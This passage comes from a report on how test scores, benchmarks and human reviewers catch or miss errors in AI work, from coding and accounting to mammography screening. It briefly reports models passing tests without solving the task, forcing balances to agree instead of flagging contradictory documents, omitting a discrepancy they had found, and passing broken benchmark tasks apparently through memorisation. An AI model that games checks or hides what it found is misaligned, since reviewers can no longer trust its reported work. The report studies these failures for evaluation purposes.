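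Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed from model to model. They accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 barely more often than those from 3.7, but more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

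Each model in METR's study had one attempt per task, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not conclude that AI systems are incapable of writing acceptable code. In a workplace, an AI system might repair a rejected change within minutes of receiving the reviewer's comment. The study is therefore better evidence of how often a first draft needs a reviewer than of how often the finished code would be bad.

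The reviews were also somewhat unrealistic. The maintainers could not run live tests, because METR had restored each project to an old state. They reviewed small changes, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply, and this made AI changes more likely to be accepted. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the 24.2-point figure should not be applied to them.

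### Whether the gap is growing

METR also found that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. If this continued, tests would become steadily more misleading. But the estimate comes from only five models and changes a lot with the choice of models and projects. The table gives the adjusted results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Models and projects included | Average gap, in points | Yearly growth of the gap, in points |
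|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a clear gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, but the estimates of the gap's growth differ even in direction, and in scikit-learn the gap appears to have shrunk. The overall growth estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and METR calls it only suggestive.

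The gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments matters more when researchers convert scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, but anyone forecasting progress from test scores alone could be wrong by a large factor.

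### Accounts that balance

Accountants have automatic checks too, but as the haulier's missing bill showed, books can balance and still be wrong.

Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, built a benchmark called AccountingBench from a year of records at a real software company. AI models closed the books each month, and the researchers compared the balances with a certified accountant's. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) quotes their results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but later in the year the difference grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, and then had trouble correcting those entries.

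An evaluator who stopped after one month would have rated these models well. Each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so a small error that nobody catches in January is still there in December, along with later ones. A controller who queries an odd balance in February also prevents some of those later errors.

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) generated sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for fictional businesses, then asked six AI models to write the journal entries, name the documents supporting each entry, and produce a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time.

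In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A balance sheet calculated from such entries can still be correct, so checking the totals would not reveal the error, but an auditor who tried to trace an amount to its invoice would find it. In this report's terms, the work is hard to use later. Stronger instructions about citations reduced the share of entries with wrong citations by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. The model seems to have had trouble picking the right invoice from among similar ones.

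Tumpati and colleagues also gave models feedback resembling a reconciliation. A program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's own entries and reported where the model's balance sheet differed, for example that its figure for current assets was $2,800 too low. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across the three models tested.

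The same feedback made the models worse at noticing bad documents. In 23 of the sets, the documents contradicted each other, and the right answer was to name the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. After the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 12 fewer sets, a drop of 52 percentage points. Qwen 3 235B did it on four fewer and Gemini 3 Flash on three fewer. Tumpati and colleagues think the differences pushed the models to make the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents. A tired bookkeeper might do the same, but a controller could phone the supplier to find out which invoice is right.

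Neither benchmark had human reviewers judge work that had passed a company's own checks, so both are only partly comparable to METR's study. FinBalance also uses cleaner documents than real ones, and the models it tested are no longer the best available. A later benchmark gives some evidence that newer models have related problems. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model may identify a discrepancy early in a month-end close and then leave it out of the final entry. A reviewer who sees only the entry would not know that the model had found the discrepancy.

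FinBalance could detect the wrong citations because its designers had listed the right documents for every entry.

### Scores based on human judgment

Evaluators who cannot list the right answers in advance can ask people to judge the work directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, product designs, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three people compared each AI system's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

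Mazeika and colleagues first tried judging work against a list of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. This was a particular problem in design, where a client may ask for a logo with a bird and three colours without saying that it should not look like a child drew it.

In October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures could be spotted without expertise, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Of the AI systems' submissions, 17.6% had corrupted files or similar technical faults. A program could check for many of these failures. Others are harder to write a rule for, such as a house that changes appearance from one drawing to the next, or a game that runs but has amateurish graphics. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions.

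AI systems have improved quickly on the index since then, even though the score depends on human judgment. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the work in the index. A client who used Fable 5.2 for all of that work would still receive unacceptable or inferior results more than half the time, and would need some way to identify them.

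The judges' reliability is hard to assess from their 94.4% agreement rate because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that AI systems succeed more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work becomes more complex.

The judges also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each submission. That is long enough to see that a floor plan doesn't match the client's sketch, but perhaps too short to discover that a spreadsheet will be impossible to update next year. Still, three judges at that pace need more than 130 hours to assess one AI system on the whole index, which helps explain why evaluators prefer automatic scoring.

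Like GDPval, the index mostly leaves out cases where the task or the inputs are wrong. The professionals who did the original work supplied the brief and the files, and the evaluators excluded projects that required talking to the client.

### Tests that reject good work

Automatic checks also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark METR had used. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

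In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the instructions described only one of three problems that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests checked all three. A human reviewer would be unlikely to reject a correct repair for either reason.

METR's main finding holds despite these faults, because it concerns changes that passed. The faults could mean that METR underestimated the models, since it assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only one task. At that rate, out of 100 attempts, about 35 would pass the tests but be rejected by maintainers, and only about two would fail the tests but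 be accepted. The sample was small and not random, so the number of wrongly rejected changes could well be higher. A change that fails a faulty test may also still be incorrect, since it can have a bug as well as the wrong function name.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the advice in July 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

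The second OpenAI audit also compared human and AI checking. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and they identified 249. The biggest disagreement was about tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' process. Raising more objections doesn't necessarily make the engineers' review better, but they were more likely to notice the fault that makes AI work look better than it is.

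The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If correct work could not pass 30% of the tasks, a model that relied on it alone could score at most 70%. Some models must therefore have passed broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient, or because the models guessed or had memorized details missing from the instructions. OpenAI found clear signs of memorization on the older benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that the project added only in a later version.

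### Mistakes in the answer key

A human expert's answer can also be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, the model's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

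Here the AI system was effectively checking the experts. If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have reported a lower score and left the physicists' mistakes uncorrected. A similar problem affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 physics questions on which the model's answers had originally been marked wrong, and attributed 86 of those results to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%.

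Audits like this tend to find scoring errors in only one direction. If researchers re-examine only the answers marked wrong, their corrections will usually raise the score, because they never review wrong answers that match a wrong key. METR's maintainers mainly examined work that had passed, so they mostly found work that had wrongly passed. To measure both kinds of error, reviewers would need to check a random sample of passes and failures without knowing which were which.

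Physics problems with a single numerical answer leave less room for taste than code review, where two maintainers can disagree about the same program indefinitely. Once the experts had corrected their solutions to the physics problems, it was clear who was right. But Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation like this only after choosing a question and working out how to make it precise. In their experience, AI agents are not good at giving up on a problem that is too hard and switching to a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers did not measure either weakness, and they could not have done so with their 50 problems, because a physicist had chosen every one.

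## Trials of reviewers working with an AI

Many reviewers now see an AI system's answer before giving their own. A radiologist may open a mammogram on which software has already marked a suspicious area, and a controller may start from an AI system's explanation of why costs rose. The suggestion may help reviewers notice something or discourage them from looking further. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

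In laboratory experiments, radiologists often follow an AI's wrong suggestions. But in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support allowed one radiologist instead of two to read many of the mammograms, with no sign of harm on the main measures. Both results can be right, largely because the experimenters chose cases in which the AI was wrong far more often than it usually is in a clinic.

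### Experiments with wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

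These drops combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. If, for example, the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice.

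*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) unaided, but only 39% (five or six) with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on these images 0.47 times a second unaided and 0.44 times a second with the AI. This change is small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

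When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, however, readers did better with it than without it. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% unaided. The software scores each mark out of 100 and displays marks scoring as low as 10, so low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged an area on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

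The readers may also have become more reluctant to call women back the second time, which would mean they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. According to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers acknowledged two further limitations: they tested only one company's software, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

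False AI marks misled some radiologists reading brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 scans with and without AI. Half the scans had at least one false AI mark. On those scans, the share of "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it, while the very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

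| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Comparison | With the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% (AI right) | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% (AI right) | 45.5% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers found that the AI had missed | 71% (no AI) | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | Healthy women cleared despite AI marks | 21% (no AI) | 39% |
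| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | "Unremarkable" ratings despite false AI marks | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |

Radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's answer may still follow a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making an assessment, and changed their assessment towards it in 33.9% when they had already made their own.

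Both rates fell to about 17% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues report that better written explanations from language models led readers to accept more correct advice, but could also make them rely too much on wrong advice.

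A radiologist can classify a scan correctly and still follow the AI's mistake about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers showed 20 radiology residents wrong AI risk estimates. The residents recommended the management that matched the AI's error in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right BI-RADS category. An evaluation that scored only the category would have marked those cases as correct.

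AI support does not always change detection much. Hall (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they scored about 4% better on a combined measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases, and they looked longer at the areas with tumours. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. The experiment tested the AI's ordinary output, so it gives a better idea of the average effect of AI support than experiments that deliberately include many AI errors.

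### AI predictions and clinical history

Radiologists can know things that image-reading software does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some alone, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI saw only the X-ray and gave a probability for each of several possible abnormalities.

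The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their own estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. Seeing the predictions helped when the AI gave a very low probability that something was wrong, but hurt when it gave an intermediate one. For example, a radiologist who had rightly ruled out pneumonia might start to doubt that judgment after seeing an AI probability of 40%. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

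Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Part of this gain may come from how Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer. They averaged the opinions of five chest specialists who had read each X-ray together with the history, so a radiologist who saw the same history would tend to agree with them more. But the history probably did contain relevant information, since it brought the radiologists closer to the specialists. For instance, if a lung looks cloudy, a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely. Newer AI systems that can read clinical notes might use this information too.

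Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in combining the AI's opinion with their own. A simplified version of their model is:

new odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if they didn't. A *b* of 1 means a person gives the AI the right weight. The radiologists' *b* was below 1, so they gave it too little. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

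In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the radiologist gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), the odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. But the AI was reacting to the same shadow, so its prediction adds little to what the radiologist already knows. Suppose its likelihood ratio given the shadow is only 1.2. The correct odds are then 0.3, or a probability of 23%, so the radiologist moved too far even while giving the AI's prediction less than full weight.

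This also explains how readers can underuse an AI on average but still follow some of its worst advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine their own opinion with the AI's properly, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. A hospital that shows every radiologist the AI's prediction may get less from either than it expects.

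### Effort and accountability

Reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion because checking it is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Many experiments may exaggerate automation bias for this reason. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on online workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in the answers. The other four studies all used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. This explanation fits the mammography results less well, because the readers were specialists doing a familiar task, although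 no patient's health depended on their answers.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments on what they call AI complacency, in which employees deliberately leave AI output unchecked even when it contains systematic errors. They identify a lack of accountability for monitoring as the underlying cause. If they are right, employers could fix the problem fairly easily. According to iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency*, Le and Kunz advise employers to make sure employees know that someone will ask what they reviewed and why they approved it.

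Earlier experiments on accountability had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students identified targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable performed differently, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

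Professionals may gain less from added accountability because they already expect to answer for their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the results. Accountability might matter more in offices where nobody feels responsible for an AI-written document. Success, a business magazine, describes an experiment in which 1,261 managers and executives reviewed documents with planted errors. Calling the AI a teammate made little difference overall. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked work from an AI "teammate" 16% less intensively than work from an unnamed AI tool, and relied more on other people to catch errors. This result comes from only part of the sample, so it needs repeating.

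Accountability can also encourage people to follow the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to act on the AI's marks even when they are probably false. To encourage independent checking, a hospital would also have to protect radiologists who overrule the AI for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

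### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The analysis excluded 19 of the women.

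In MASAI's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to an average of roughly 1.1.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
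| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually less aggressive | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant and similar across age groups and levels of breast density. It applied to invasive cancers but not to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Specificity was equal, so the AI group's extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Adding a second human reader usually increases both detections and false alarms.

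### The non-inferiority margin

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

A difference of that size could easily be chance. If the two methods were equally good, random variation in counts this small would typically produce a gap of about 13 in either direction. Gommers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as theirs would occur about 41% of the time if there were no real difference. The trial therefore does not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists among its takeaways.

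MASAI was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was much worse than double reading. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they had to rule out, with the usual level of confidence, an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the top of that range is below 1.20. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

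The result is compatible with anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase in interval cancers. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, which some people might consider too many even for a 44% reduction in reading. Ruling out smaller increases would take a much larger trial. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction.

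Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers differed by only about 11. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Screening may have found some of the extra cancers years early, which could help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary.

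Kristina Lång, who led the team, told Allegretto that the researchers plan to study the next screening round and the long-term rate of advanced cancers (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer of them later. The article's headline is misleading because interval cancers are by definition cancers that screening did not find.

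### How readers can follow wrong advice while screening improves

An AI system can mislead radiologists about the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and a radiologist working alone would find 70 of the cancers, including 7 of the 10 that the AI misses. With the AI, the radiologist finds 80% of the 90 cancers it marks but only 40% of the 10 it misses, a drop similar to the one that Taib and colleagues measured. That makes 72 plus 4, or 76 in all. The radiologist overlooks three cancers because of the AI but finds six more in total.

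Now suppose the AI misses 35 of the 100 cancers, the same proportion as in Taib and colleagues' test set. The radiologist still finds 80% of the 65 marked cancers and 40% of the 35 unmarked ones. That is 52 plus 14, or 66 in total, four fewer than without AI. With these invented rates, AI support helps if the AI misses fewer than a quarter of cancers and does harm if it misses more.

Experimenters include so many errors because they need enough to study. Pesapane and colleagues used a 30% error rate. Half of their mammograms showed cancer, whereas fewer than one in 100 women in MASAI had cancer. Their 36.1% therefore measures how radiologists react when the advice is wrong, and a hospital would also need to know how often the advice is wrong.

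*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 experiment on X-rays, found that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect. At those rates, an AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

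The way a hospital uses the AI also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes between using it to replace one of two readers, to sort scans by risk, and to advise a radiologist during the reading. MASAI combined sorting with advice, while most of the experiments tested only advice. Because the trial sorted scans, it could assign a second radiologist to those most likely to show cancer. Even if the AI sometimes misled the first reader of those scans, the second could still catch the mistake.

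MASAI also compared AI-supported screening with actual double reading, in which two radiologists missed about 26% of cancers by the trial's measure. AI-supported screening could therefore do better without being perfect.

### AI in place of the second reader

Other researchers have tested AI as an independent second reader. The first radiologist can then read the mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, which removes one opportunity for automation bias. If the two readings differ, the case goes to arbitration to decide whether to call the woman back.

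*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases (about 17%) that needed it, following their normal procedure. Replacing the second reader with AI was non-inferior in both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%. Including arbitration matters because a tired arbitrator can dismiss a cancer that the AI found, and an AI that disagrees too often can use up the time it was supposed to save. But the study was retrospective, so the readers' decisions did not affect the women's care.

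A Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower found that both AI with one radiologist and AI alone were on par with two radiologists, AuntMinnie reported in 2023. In Hungary, clinics had been using AI in screening since 2021, and the cardiologist Eric Topol describes a study there that found more cancers and reduced radiologists' workload by more than 30%. Together with MASAI, these studies are good evidence that the second human reader of a mammogram is often replaceable. Radiologists may still have caught some cancers that the AI missed, but the studies show that, overall, the AI compensated for whatever the missing reader would have found.

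### What MASAI did not test

At least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test screening without radiologists. The remaining radiologist could overrule the software, and may have found cancers that it scored as low-risk. Hospitals would need to know how many cancers were found this way before removing that radiologist too. Dembrower's result for AI alone suggests that the number might be small, but it does not replace a randomised trial of screening without radiologists.

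MASAI's published results also do not show how often the AI misled a radiologist. To find out, Lång's team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms, so it can compare how radiologists did on similar low-risk scans with and without seeing the AI's opinion. If radiologists in the AI group missed more of the cancers that the software scored as low-risk, that would be evidence of automation bias in real screening. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original mammograms.

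The screening lasted only about 20 months, and the trial did not test how well radiologists could read afterwards without AI. Radiologists who trained before AI arrived may keep skills that their successors never develop. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends particular care with residents and young radiologists. She also warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might not notice if a software update made it worse. She suggests that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases.

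The results may not apply everywhere. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI support could not reduce the workload by replacing a second reader. The results might also differ with other software, or with radiologists who were better or worse than Sweden's.

MASAI's outcomes concern breast cancer and how it was found. If staff filed a mammogram under the wrong woman's name, the mistake could eventually appear as an interval cancer, but the count would not reveal the cause. If the only result was that a healthy woman received someone else's letter, the mistake might not appear at all. Both groups also kept the people who positioned the women, took the images and dealt with questions, so comparing the groups does not show what errors those people caught. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but a missing freight bill may never be discovered,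 so an accounting firm that copied the trial would have more trouble counting what its reviewers missed.

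## Workplaces where AI now does the first draft

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. Employers rarely introduce AI that way. Staff start using it when they like, or when a manager tells them to, and employers learn about errors mainly from records they kept for other reasons. Workplace data therefore show fairly clearly that AI speeds up work, but are much less clear about how it affects errors.

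### Closing the books with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, working with a company that sells AI accounting software. The software can suggest a category for each transaction and give each suggestion a confidence score.

The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) summarizes the main results. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, a reduction of about three and a half hours a week. AI users closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, which by the post's calculation is about 14 days after month-end instead of nearly 22. Their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

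The accountants or their employers chose whether to use AI, so some of these differences may have existed before they adopted it. For example, a well-organised firm might close its books quickly and also buy new software early.

Choi and Xie present the extra detail and speed as improvements in reporting quality, but neither measures errors. They measured detail by the number of different accounts in the ledger, and more accounts mean more places to put a transaction by mistake. For example, a firm might replace one payroll account with separate accounts for bonuses, benefits and meals. If the software then files a client dinner under staff meals, the ledger still counts as more detailed despite the error.

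Detail can still help a checker. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on overheads, including $10,000 on insurance, and a bookkeeper records the insurance bill twice. Total overheads rise by only 5%, which a controller might attribute to inflation. A separate insurance account in the ledger would show the controller that insurance had doubled.

Extra accounts would not reveal a bill that nobody recorded, and closing the books faster could make such an omission more likely. The haulier in the earlier example sends its bills a few weeks late. An accountant who closes after 22 days may have the bill by then, but one who closes after 14 has to remember that it is coming and estimate it. Experienced accountants seem to have been careful about such work. Compared with less experienced colleagues, they used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, the entries for costs a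 company owes but has not yet recorded.

### When the software is unsure

Experienced accountants also stepped in more often when the software gave a low confidence score. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions at face value even then. In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, Choi and Xie wrote more cautiously that less experienced accountants "may" rely on the AI when its confidence is low, or may underuse its suggestions.

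Experience may not be enough protection. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes the researchers' more general concern that accountants tend to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. This resembles the automation bias in the mammography experiments, although following a suggestion is a mistake only if the suggestion is wrong.

Choi and Xie ran a pilot experiment to address the bias that arises when firms choose whether to adopt AI. The experiment's public registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), describes a plan to assign accountants by coin flip, with 50 using AI and 50 working without it. In the pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence about errors than the ledgers provide.

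The pilot was also meant to show what happens when the AI is wrong, but Choi and Xie describe that analysis as preliminary. As in mammography, people can accept some bad suggestions even when average accuracy improves. Categorising starts from a transaction that somebody has already recorded, so it cannot show whether AI users would catch an omission like the haulier's bill.

### What the largest audit firms measured

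The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, such as programs that search a company's journal entries for unusual ones. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. They did count how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm compared usage with targets.

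All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with what they expected. Like a model evaluation, such a test shows what the tool does with the right data. The firms left each audit team to make sure the tool's input data were complete and accurate, and some of the approval forms did not spell out this duty. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the form. The others said they covered limitations in training or guidance.

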